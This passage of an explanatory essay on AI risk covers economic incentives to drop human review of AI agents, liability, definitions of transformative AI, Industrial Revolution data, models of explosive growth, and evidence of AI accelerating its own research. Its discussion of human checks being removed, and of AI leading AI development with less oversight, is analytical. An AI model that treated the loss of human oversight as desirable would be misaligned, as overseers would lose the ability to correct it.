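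The incentive to remove human review grows as AI improves. Suppose an agent takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person takes ten minutes to review it. Skipping the review makes the process 1.2 times as fast. If a better agent needs only one minute, skipping the review makes it 11 times as fast. The reviewer may also add less as the agent improves. Gwern cites chess contests between teams of people and computers, in which the human players at first contributed a great deal. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

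Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to examine or which experiment to run learns more efficiently. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. This argument is less convincing than the economic one, because an agent first has to learn when acting doesn't help, and today's models acquire much of their ability by learning to predict text, without acting on the world.

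By 2026, much of the software industry was behaving as Gwern predicted, including OpenAI's researchers and experienced users of Claude Code. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls, too many for a person to consider one by one. The website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which argues that advanced AI threatens human survival, gives the same commercial explanation, that companies build agents because users want them.

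This supports the premise that people will give AI more autonomy, at least in programming, where mistakes are often easy to undo. It is weaker evidence that they will do so in hospitals or power grids. In Anthropic's data, agents worked with much less autonomy on patients' records than on meeting reminders.

### What could hold delegation back

Gwern concedes that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, although the pressure to use them will remain. Karnofsky considered whether a team might build an agent to beat its rivals to power. He thought that a team that reckless would also ignore safety theory, and that the remedy was therefore to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

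Legal liability can change whether a company has a financial reason to take precautions. Suppose a reviewer costs $10 per task and prevents a 0.1% chance of a $50,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $50. A company that has to pay for the whole loss will keep the reviewer. If it expects to pay only a tenth, the reviewer saves it $5 per task, so it will do without one and leave others to bear most of the loss. According to Bengio and colleagues, how to assign liability for harm caused by agents is an open problem, particularly when several agents interact and nobody can tell where the failure began.

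Customers can have a similar effect by refusing to buy agents they don't trust. At the summit in India, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI to aviation. Singapore doesn't make aircraft, but she said it could hardly have become a thriving air hub without strict safety standards. Airlines compete while obeying common rules, so competition doesn't always have to reduce safety. The comparison is weaker for harm to outsiders, because a customer has little reason to pay more to prevent it.

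Liability also deters least when the possible harm is greatest. A company worth $10 million that risks causing a $10 billion disaster can lose only its $10 million. Rules that apply before anyone uses an agent don't depend on the company's ability to pay afterwards. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating how autonomously an agent operates. To help against the risk described here, a certificate would have to cover how customers use the agent as well as its design.

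## What a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would be

The argument's third premise, that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is a bigger claim than it may sound. Average income worldwide has risen about fourteenfold since 1820, and life expectancy has more than doubled. AI could put millions of people out of work and make its owners extremely rich without changing society nearly that much.

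### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky recognised that his rough definition, AI that "precipitates" a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed one. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
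- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, without help and at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Neither definition implies the other. If AI could do most jobs cheaply but governments banned it from nearly all of them, it would meet the second definition without changing much. Conversely, AI might speed up human scientists enough to bring about a transition even if it couldn't do all their work alone.

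Karnofsky focused on effects because he was deciding what a grant-maker should work on, which depended on how many people a development would affect and how deeply. This also let him set aside questions such as whether a machine could be conscious. Other terms describe what a system can do. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), in the Wikipedia definition he used, is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. *Superintelligence*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all areas of interest. A system that revolutionised materials science but couldn't write a decent letter would be neither, but it could be transformative if its discoveries changed the economy enough.

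Karnofsky expected that AGI or superintelligence would probably count as transformative too, though it might not if it were very expensive. Few employers would replace anyone with a machine that cost $10,000 an hour, even if it could do any office job.

The detailed definition is partly about abilities, though, because its second condition concerns what AI could do and at what cost, whether or not anyone uses it. That makes the condition easier to check in advance, but AI could meet it before having any large effect.

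Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who read the rough definition think it means something much smaller. He partly blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that business writers and officials use for the spread of AI and other new technologies. The phrase implies three earlier revolutions of similar size, but on the measures he charted, the change that followed the first was far larger than anything associated with the second and third. He also specifies that the full effects need not arrive soon after the technology does, as long as they are more or less "locked in".

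### What the Industrial Revolution changed

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain to about 1760–1830. To gauge how large a change it was, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Muehlhauser, 2017) uses six measures of human well-being that go back to 1000 BC: life expectancy, income per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, the share of people living in a democracy, and the military power of the leading societies, as a proxy for technology in general. Muehlhauser found no long-run data on happiness or trust between people.

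All six measures change course sharply soon after 1800, with extreme poverty falling and the other five rising. Muehlhauser assumes that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause, but says this is "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove.

Economic historians have since improved some of the estimates. The world income figure in the table below comes from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which announced an update to a large database of historical incomes. The British incomes come from Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022), and the population and coal figures from Wrigley's *The Path to Sustained Growth* (2016). The energy figure is an estimate by the consultancy Thunder Said Energy and counts only energy that does something useful.

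| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World income per person | Up 1,271%, or about fourteenfold | 1820 to 2020 |
| British income per person, in 1990 dollars | From about $800 to about $3,000 | Early 1300s to mid-1800s |
| UK income per person | Up almost sevenfold | 1870 to 2018 |
| Population of England | From 3.04 million to 16.73 million | 1561 to 1851 |
| Coal output in England | Up twentyfold | 1700 to mid-1800s |
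| Useful energy per person in Britain | From about 1 to over 3 megawatt-hours a year | 1600s to mid-1800s |
| World life expectancy | From 25–30 years to about 66 | Before 1800 to 2000 |

Life expectancy gives a sense of the scale. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to the average American life. The worldwide gain since the Industrial Revolution is about 36 years, nearly 13 times as much. Before then, average life expectancy may have varied by about five years over the centuries. Even the Black Death, which by Muehlhauser's estimate killed nearly 10% of the world's population, had no lasting effect on life expectancy.

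The income figures are less certain. Muehlhauser's chart uses older estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, in which world income per person rises from at most $200 in 1800 to $6,539 in 2000, in 1990 prices. That is more than a thirtyfold increase, over twice the rise in the Maddison data. Broadberry explains that the poorest people need about $400 a year to survive, so a society's average should not fall below that. By this test, DeLong's early figures are too low to take literally. The Maddison figure is safer but still inexact, because the results depend on which year's prices researchers use to compare countries, a problem that Bolt and van Zanden (2025) examine in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*.

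Averages also don't show who gained or when. About 20% of English people were still living at bare subsistence in the nineteenth century, down from about 40% just before the Black Death. Life expectancy began to rise in the first industrial countries in the early nineteenth century but stayed low elsewhere for much longer. A person born in India in 1850 could have lived through the Industrial Revolution without benefiting much from it.

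Energy use changed earlier than income. According to Wrigley's article for VoxEU, people and draught animals supplied about half of England's energy in Tudor times, and firewood supplied most of the rest; coal supplied half by about 1700 and well over 90% by the mid-nineteenth century. Thunder Said Energy estimates that the coal supply rose fortyfold between 1660 and 1860, while the useful energy each person got from coal rose only about 6.5-fold. Early engines wasted most of their fuel, and far more people were sharing the coal by 1860.

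### Slow growth that kept going

Economic growth during the Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. Broadberry estimates that income per person grew by 0.13% a year in England between 1086 and 1700, and by 0.48% a year in Britain between 1700 and 1870. At the second rate, incomes take about 145 years to double. Between 1950 and 1973, incomes grew by 2.4% a year, a rate that doubles them in under 30 years. British growth averaged 0.3% a year between 2007 and 2018, which economists regard as worryingly weak but is not much lower than the rate during the Industrial Revolution.

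Small differences in growth compound if they last. Over a century, growth of 0.13% a year raises incomes by 14%, and growth of 0.48% raises them by 61%. The UK's average since 1870, about 1.3%, multiplies them by 3.6. This is why the change is obvious on a chart of several centuries but hard to see on a chart of 20 years.

British income per person had also grown faster in some earlier periods than it did during the Industrial Revolution. It rose by 0.54% a year between the 1340s and the 1400s, and by 0.88% a year between the 1640s and the 1690s. But the population fell sharply in the first period, because of the Black Death, and slightly in the second. A falling population leaves more land for each person, but growth of this kind can't go on for long. In the nineteenth century, income per person rose while the population was growing quickly, which is much harder to achieve.

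Broadberry argues that Britain pulled ahead mainly because its economy shrank less often and less severely than other countries' economies. Italy and Spain also grew at times but tended to lose the gains afterwards. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, put more weight on industry. They find no trend growth in income per person before the 1660s, then one acceleration before the Industrial Revolution and another after it. They consider faster growth in industrial output the hallmark of the revolution itself. Broadberry's figures show industrial output growing by 0.63% a year from 1700 to 1759 and by 3% a year from 1801 to 1851. The change would have been visible in cotton towns long before it showed up clearly in average national income.

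Some historians doubt that there was a revolution at all. In *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, Mokyr notes that a growing number consider the term "Industrial Revolution" too vague or want to drop it. The economy was also growing in the centuries before. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) shows that income per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. Technology can also improve while incomes stay flat. In a comment that DeLong quotes, the journalist Matthew Yglesias points out that better techniques could feed more people without making the average person richer, because the population grew to match.

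AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots the size of the world economy against the time it took to double, and finds that the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. The analysis is very crude, as the page acknowledges, but it raises doubt about whether the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past or the stage at which an older acceleration became visible. The answer matters for models of future growth, though people's lives changed enormously in either case.

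### Degrees of transformation

Many technologies change society a lot, but less than the Industrial Revolution did. Economists call some of these *general-purpose technologies*. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) uses a standard definition, in which such a technology starts with a lot of room for improvement, comes to be widely used for many purposes, and has many spillover effects. Steam engines, electricity and computers all qualify.

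Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare changes by their irreversibility, breadth and extremity. A change is *practically irreversible* if no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. Its *breadth* is how many parts of life it affects, and its *extremity* is how large the effects are. Irreversibility alone doesn't make a change important. Their example is the QWERTY keyboard layout, which many consider poor but people still use because switching would be so inconvenient.

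They use these tests to define three levels of transformative AI:

| Level | What it could change irreversibly | Comparison from history |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area of society, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Most important parts of life, by enough to alter measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

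Only the top level matches Karnofsky's definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that existing AI could reach the lowest level through mass surveillance or swarms of armed drones. They suggested that the middle level might come from better language models, and the top level from systems that can together do most economically useful work. One level doesn't necessarily lead to the next. Nuclear weapons, for example, never developed into a technology that changed most of daily life. AI might also reach the top level without passing through the others, which would give less warning.

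### Four technologies as tests

**Electricity** is the hardest case. It is irreversible in practice, since cutting it off would now kill huge numbers of people, and it affects nearly everything. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still place it below the Industrial Revolution because it did not on its own cause such an extreme change in the measures. This comparison isn't quite fair, because their "Industrial Revolution" includes the long period of growth that followed, much of which came after electricity arrived. In DeLong's series, world income per person roughly tripled in the nineteenth century and rose almost tenfold in the twentieth. Life expectancy worldwide more than doubled after 1900. Electricity must have contributed to some of this, so counting all of it towards the Industrial Revolution understates electricity's effect.

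**The internet** is broad and probably irreversible, but it has had no obvious effect on British incomes. They grew by 2.4% a year between 1995 and 2007, the same rate as between 1950 and 1973, and growth then slowed to 0.3%. Growth might have been even weaker without the internet, and free services such as online maps add little to measured income. Still, these figures show no change like that of the nineteenth century, so the internet doesn't appear to be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, even though many people use it for hours every day.

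**Nuclear weapons** appear at the lowest level because they changed relations between the great powers but had little effect on most of the economy. They did strongly affect military power, one of Muehlhauser's six measures. The table ranks them by what they have done so far, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by what a technology has the *potential* to do. A large nuclear war could reverse two centuries of progress on most of the measures, so by that definition nuclear weapons arguably belong at the top. Anyone applying the levels to AI has to choose between actual and potential effects, because a dangerous technology that has had small effects so far may still have very large ones.

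The printing press reached Europe in the middle of the fifteenth century, but these measures hardly changed. Crafts and Mills find no trend growth in British income per person for about another 200 years. Yet Mokyr's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, as Broadberry summarises it, relies on scientists, engineers and craftsmen exchanging useful knowledge, and it's hard to imagine them doing so on such a scale without printed books. The press may have been necessary for the transition without having precipitated it in any ordinary sense. Karnofsky's definition doesn't specify how long a technology can take to have its effect, or how large a part it must play in causing the transition.

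### Recognising the change in time

As the printing press suggests, a problem with defining transformative technology only by its eventual effects is that people may not be able to identify it until it is too late to prepare.

An economist in the 1830s with Broadberry's data would have seen that income per person had grown by 0.34% a year since the 1690s, well under half the rate of the previous half-century. The economist could reasonably have concluded that British progress was slowing. If, as Muehlhauser suggests, effects can be locked in before they arrive, a major change is even harder to recognize at the time, because nobody can tell from a chart what is already locked in.

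The objection is a smaller problem for forecasts than for warning systems. People can estimate the probability of a war before it happens, and Karnofsky estimated the probability of transformative AI in the same way. But a government that wanted to introduce precautions once AI became transformative would need a sign it could observe in advance.

Karnofsky's second condition comes closest to providing one. Researchers could estimate each year what share of 2016 wages went to tasks that AI can now do at a similar cost, and watch whether it approaches half. This would be an imperfect guide, because the condition has no time limit. Farming employed 57% of England's workers in 1381 and 1.4% of the UK's in 2005. Machines and better methods took over most of the work that medieval people did, but this happened over centuries, and people found other jobs. Losing the same share of work in ten years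 would be a very different experience.

### A cluster of causes

Another objection is that no single technology caused the Industrial Revolution, so it makes little sense to expect AI to cause another one. In *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution*, Clark (2002) describes advances in cotton, iron and steel, power, shipping, railways and farming that together more than doubled the productivity of the British economy. Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of progress, thinks it short-sighted to focus on steam and coal.

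*England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* dates the point at which coal overtook firewood to the early seventeenth century, long before steam engines were common, so steam was not the reason the English switched. They used coal mainly to provide heat for industry. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in the ancient world and no industrial revolution followed, so the engine by itself was not enough to start one.

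Historians also disagree about why the advances came together in Britain. Broadberry compares two leading explanations. Robert Allen emphasises that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal. In countries with cheaper workers and more expensive fuel, the same machines would at first have lost money. Mokyr emphasises Enlightenment culture, in which scientists and skilled craftsmen worked together on practical problems. Broadberry thinks both can be right. If so, a powerful technology may need suitable prices and institutions before it has much effect.

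This is a serious problem for the third condition in Karnofsky's definition, which requires AI to be the most significant driver of a transition. It isn't clear that steam power would meet that condition for the Industrial Revolution. The rough definition is easier to meet, because a technology can precipitate a change that also has other causes.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that no single technology has clearly caused a change of this size, but they argue that AI may be closer to a method for producing many technologies, including systems that process language, recognise images and control robots. That makes the comparison with the Industrial Revolution more plausible, although one could describe electricity in much the same way, as the source of the light bulb, the telephone and the electric motor.

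A better reply, from Karnofsky, is that people brought about both earlier revolutions largely by discovering new technologies and ideas. Unlike steam engines and power stations, an AI that could do the work of scientists would therefore add to the supply of inventors as well as inventions, and it might help to produce a cluster of advances like the one Clark describes. But this reply depends on AI being able to do research in many fields, and on people being able to build and use what it discovers.

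## Whether AI could raise economic growth that much

The world economy has recently grown at roughly 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in 23 years. Some researchers think AI could raise growth to 30% a year or more, which would double output in under three years. They call this *explosive growth*.

Ten years of 30% annual growth would raise output about fourteenfold. If the population stayed the same, average income would rise as much in that decade as it did between 1820 and 2020. AI could still match the Industrial Revolution without explosive growth, since at 3% a year output rises fourteenfold in about 90 years. Explosive growth would mainly give people much less time to adjust.

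*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments on both sides. It defines explosive growth as output exceeding its previous record by 30% in a year, so a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count. Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 are about even, but they warn against putting much confidence in that estimate. Tom Davidson used the same 30% threshold in an influential 2021 report. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if AI becomes advanced enough. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2023) reports a figure of 10%, without that condition.

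### The argument step by step

The case for explosive growth has four steps:

1. Output depends on capital (such as machines and buildings), labour, and ideas about how to use them.
2. People can reinvest output in more machines, but they can't build more workers.
3. AI that could do all human work would remove that limit, because factories could build more computers to run it on.
4. AI that could do research would also speed up the supply of ideas.

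In the past, when people found better ways to grow food, the population grew, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke down around 1900, when richer families in many countries began to have fewer children. Davidson, as Andersson Lipcsey summarises him, thinks AI could create a similar loop in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

This account fits the broad historical pattern. Growth accelerated while population depended on output, then stopped accelerating in the twentieth century as population growth slowed. AI Impacts' crude chart suggests that the Industrial Revolution was one stage of an older acceleration, which the feedback loop between people and ideas could explain. But Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the oldest data are doubtful, and that institutions such as law and property rights may matter more than the number of people having ideas.

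### Why reproducible labour isn't enough for acceleration

A *production function* is a formula that relates output to what goes into it. A common one is:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital, and *A* is productivity, which grows as people find better ideas.

If a country doubles its capital but not its labour, output rises by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Giving the same machinists twice as many lathes doesn't help much. Each further doubling takes twice as much new capital as the one before and again adds only 23%, so growth from reinvestment alone slows down.

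If AI systems can do the workers' jobs, the country can double *L* as well. Output then doubles, since 2^0.7 × 2^0.3 = 2. An economy twice as large has twice as much to reinvest, so it keeps growing exponentially, at a percentage rate that may be high but doesn't rise.

Better ideas can make economic growth accelerate, even though new ones get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the United States which implies that doubling the resources for research eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If AI lets an economy double its labour, capital and research, output rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The economy then has more than twice as much to reinvest, so its growth rate rises.

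| What people can increase by reinvesting | Output after doubling it | Growth from reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.23 times | Slows down |
| Capital and labour | 2 times | Stays at the same rate |
| Capital, labour and ideas | About 2.5 times | Accelerates |

The last result can hold even if doubling labour and capital less than doubles output. Suppose land is scarce, so doubling them raises output by only 60%. The 25% gain from ideas still brings the total to 1.6 × 1.25 = 2 times the original output, which is just enough to keep growth steady. If doubling them raises output by more than 60%, growth accelerates. In Erdil and Besiroglu's notation, output is proportional to *K*^β, where *K* now includes AI workers, and growth accelerates if β exceeds 0.68.

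If this kind of acceleration continued indefinitely, output would become infinite in a finite time. For example, if the first doubling of output took 23 years and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 115 years. Nothing real can grow infinitely, so the model must stop being accurate at some point. The important question is whether that happens before or after growth reaches 30% a year.

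Steady growth could also be explosive if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, without any new ideas, growth would exceed 30% a year if an AI system that replaces one worker costs less than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest. They estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second. On 2023 hardware, a system that matched it would cost about $15,000, and reinvesting 20% of output would be enough. Western countries have often saved that much.

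The result depends heavily on how many calculations the brain is estimated to do. If it does ten times as many, the AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to reinvest everything it produced. The cost estimate also leaves out robots' bodies and how much chip prices would rise if everyone wanted chips at once. But computing hardware was halving in price about every two and a half years, which would lower the cost.

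Another objection is that adding workers doesn't necessarily make anyone richer. If a country's population and output both double, the average person has no more than before. But AI workers don't consume what they make, so people would have to want much more of what the economy already produces. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would raise output enormously without any new technology.

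### How one slow task limits the rest

The argument so far assumes that AI does all the work. If AI does only most of it, the remaining tasks may hold back growth as *bottlenecks*, slow or scarce tasks that limit output however cheap the other tasks become. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones built a model in which an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow slowly for this reason.

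How much a bottleneck matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is below 1, every task is essential. For example, a restaurant with unlimited food but only one cook can't serve unlimited meals.

Suppose output depends equally on two tasks, with an elasticity of one half. If *X* and *Z* are the amounts of each task that people get done, output is:

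*Y* = 2 / (1/*X* + 1/*Z*)

When both amounts are 1, output is 1. If AI makes the first task ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes it infinitely productive, 1/*X* falls to zero and output only doubles, to 2, even though the task is half the economy.

This assumes that everyone who used to do the first task stops contributing. If they all move to the second task and are just as good at it, *Z* doubles as well and output reaches 4. The real outcome would fall between these cases, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician.

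Jones and Tonetti use the first version of this calculation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a preliminary paper. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of one half. If all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, became infinitely productive, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. If the freed workers and equipment moved to other tasks and were equally productive there, the gain would be nearly 80%.

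The table extends both versions to larger shares of equally important tasks. Each figure is the factor by which output rises if AI becomes infinitely productive at that share of the tasks.

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Elasticity 0.3, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.3, everyone moves | Elasticity 0.5, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
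| 75% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |

Much of the dispute about explosive growth is about which of these figures is most realistic. Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise the hundredfold rise in the bottom right corner, which would mean average growth of over 30% a year if it took less than about 17 years. A 7.2-fold rise over 20 years would mean growth of about 10% a year, which is similar to China's during its boom and well short of explosive.

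Nobody has a good measurement of the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how easily one task replaces another. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates between 0.45 and 0.87, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite another estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. But the published estimates describe how easily machines replace workers, and Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from the elasticity between tasks once companies can change which tasks they automate.

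Calling AI "infinitely productive" is also an exaggeration. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, full automation could raise output at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run perhaps 100 million human-level AI workers, fewer than the number of workers in the United States.

### Automating the bottleneck

But AI may learn to do the remaining tasks too. Companies would have a strong reason to automate them, because the last slow task in a process is the most valuable one to speed up. If AI takes over tasks at a steady pace, growth is slow at first and becomes very fast when few tasks remain. Slow growth in the early years is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth later.

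Jones and Tonetti agree that this is possible, and their model covers three cases. If AI can eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people must always do 5% of tasks, output rises about 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, or more if workers move into those tasks. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If the share of human work shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, either result is possible. They suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as teaching kindergarten and rewiring old buildings.

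They simulate this model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve:

- **As in American business since 1950:** growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had not accelerated. For about 75 years, it makes almost no visible difference whether AI will eventually be able to do every task.
- **As in the computer industry:** growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

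The second simulation is an extreme case because it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. The first relies on ChatGPT's estimate of which tasks machines have taken over since 1950, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". When they assume automation was only half as fast, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

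Some readers think both simulations are too cautious. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two groups to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Both groups could accept the same formula and still disagree about how soon AI will be able to do jobs such as rewiring a house.

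### Limits that better software may not remove

Some experiments take a fixed amount of time. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes at least five years, however quickly AI analyses the results. Better theories could reduce the number of failed trials, and companies could run more trials at once, but neither would make a single trial shorter. This limit is much weaker in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check an idea in minutes.

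**Energy and land** would stop explosive growth eventually, but not soon. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up. If output grew by 30% a year with no gains in efficiency, it would fill all the habitable land in about 16 years and need all the sunlight in about 26. After 16 years, output would be 67 times as large. These estimates are generous because they leave no room for farms or forests.

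The speed of construction may limit growth sooner. Power stations, mines and chip factories take years to build. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years, and explosive growth would have to be roughly twice as fast as that. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help close the gap by assisting with construction. They think energy, land and capital are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, though they can't rule it out.

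**Regulation** could keep people in jobs that AI could do, for example by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades when breaking them could be so profitable. England once banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s until England gave up the policy in the 1840s. These bans were meant to keep a technology from England's rivals while England used it at home, so their failure is weaker evidence about whether a government could limit a technology within its own borders, as many do with nuclear power.

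**Demand for human work** could also preserve some bottlenecks. People may still want a human nursery teacher even if a robot is just as good, and they watch football partly because people play it. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection may underestimate AI that could flexibly replace people. How much this demand would slow growth depends on how willing people are to accept more of other goods and services instead, which is another elasticity of substitution.

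Finally, people may have to stay involved because they can't trust AI to work alone. If a person must approve every important decision, approval is a task that AI can't take over. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which problems of this kind leave people doing 25% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third. By their formula, output rises eightfold, which would not count as explosive growth if it took more than about eight years.

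This creates a tension between the first and third premises of the argument about AI risk, because human checks that reduce the danger from AI agents may also slow the growth that makes AI transformative. The fastest growth is most likely if people have removed those checks, either because AI has become reliable or because they no longer require it to be.

AI could be dangerous even if growth stays slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay AI's benefits, because every link has to work to produce something. The dangers may come sooner, because breaking one link may be enough to cause serious damage. For example, an AI system that was superhuman only at programming could help someone hack the financial system.

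### Evidence from AI research itself

AI research is the best place to look for early signs of the feedback loop, because AI that improves AI could later speed up other work. AI research is also mostly done on computers, so it avoids many physical bottlenecks.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at level 4 or above rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, where level 3 means AI does large parts of the work under close direction. None of the areas Anthropic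 measured had reached level 5.

This is a very fast increase, but it comes from Anthropic's assessment of its own product. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used internal records such as Slack messages, which may not fully show who did what.

The share of work that AI leads also differs from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their usual pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real figure could be higher because AI also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or lower because people have to check what it does. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not believe the work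 was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

By then, human code review had already become the slowest step at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world needs a plan to hit the brakes*. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, the computing version of Gwern's point that human steps limit how much AI can speed up a process.

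AI may also find the easy improvements first. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest's 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that each further 1% of speed took people about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500, though METR considers this estimate very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, and the models made only small contributions.

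*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent doing this kind of work to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it can look very productive in a new orchard but contribute little in one where people have already picked those branches. If the agent is limited in the same way, its early results would be a poor guide to how much it could do in the long run.

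### Whether the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it would take for AI to accelerate its own development without any growth in human staff or computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. They study a loop in which better training methods produce more capable AI, which then helps find still better methods.

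They measure methods by *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Progress accelerates only if a 1% rise in efficiency increases the amount of new improvement by more than 1%. The condition is:

*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

The first term, *a*, is the direct effect of past progress on new progress, and is small if ideas get harder to find. The second term, *bc*, is the effect through AI, where *b* is how strongly capability increases new improvements and *c* is how strongly efficiency increases capability. In an invented example where *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.8, so the growth rate gradually falls. If AI becomes more useful for research and *b* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and the growth rate increases.

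Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 15% would multiply productivity by about 4, and gains of 9% by about 2.4. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but that it has been getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon.

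The estimate relies partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers, Cunningham and Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The conclusion is useful mainly for identifying what companies would need to measure. For example, there are no public data on how much computing power they use to run AI for research.

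Computing power could be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If every new idea needs an experiment that takes a lot of computing power, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far extra research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

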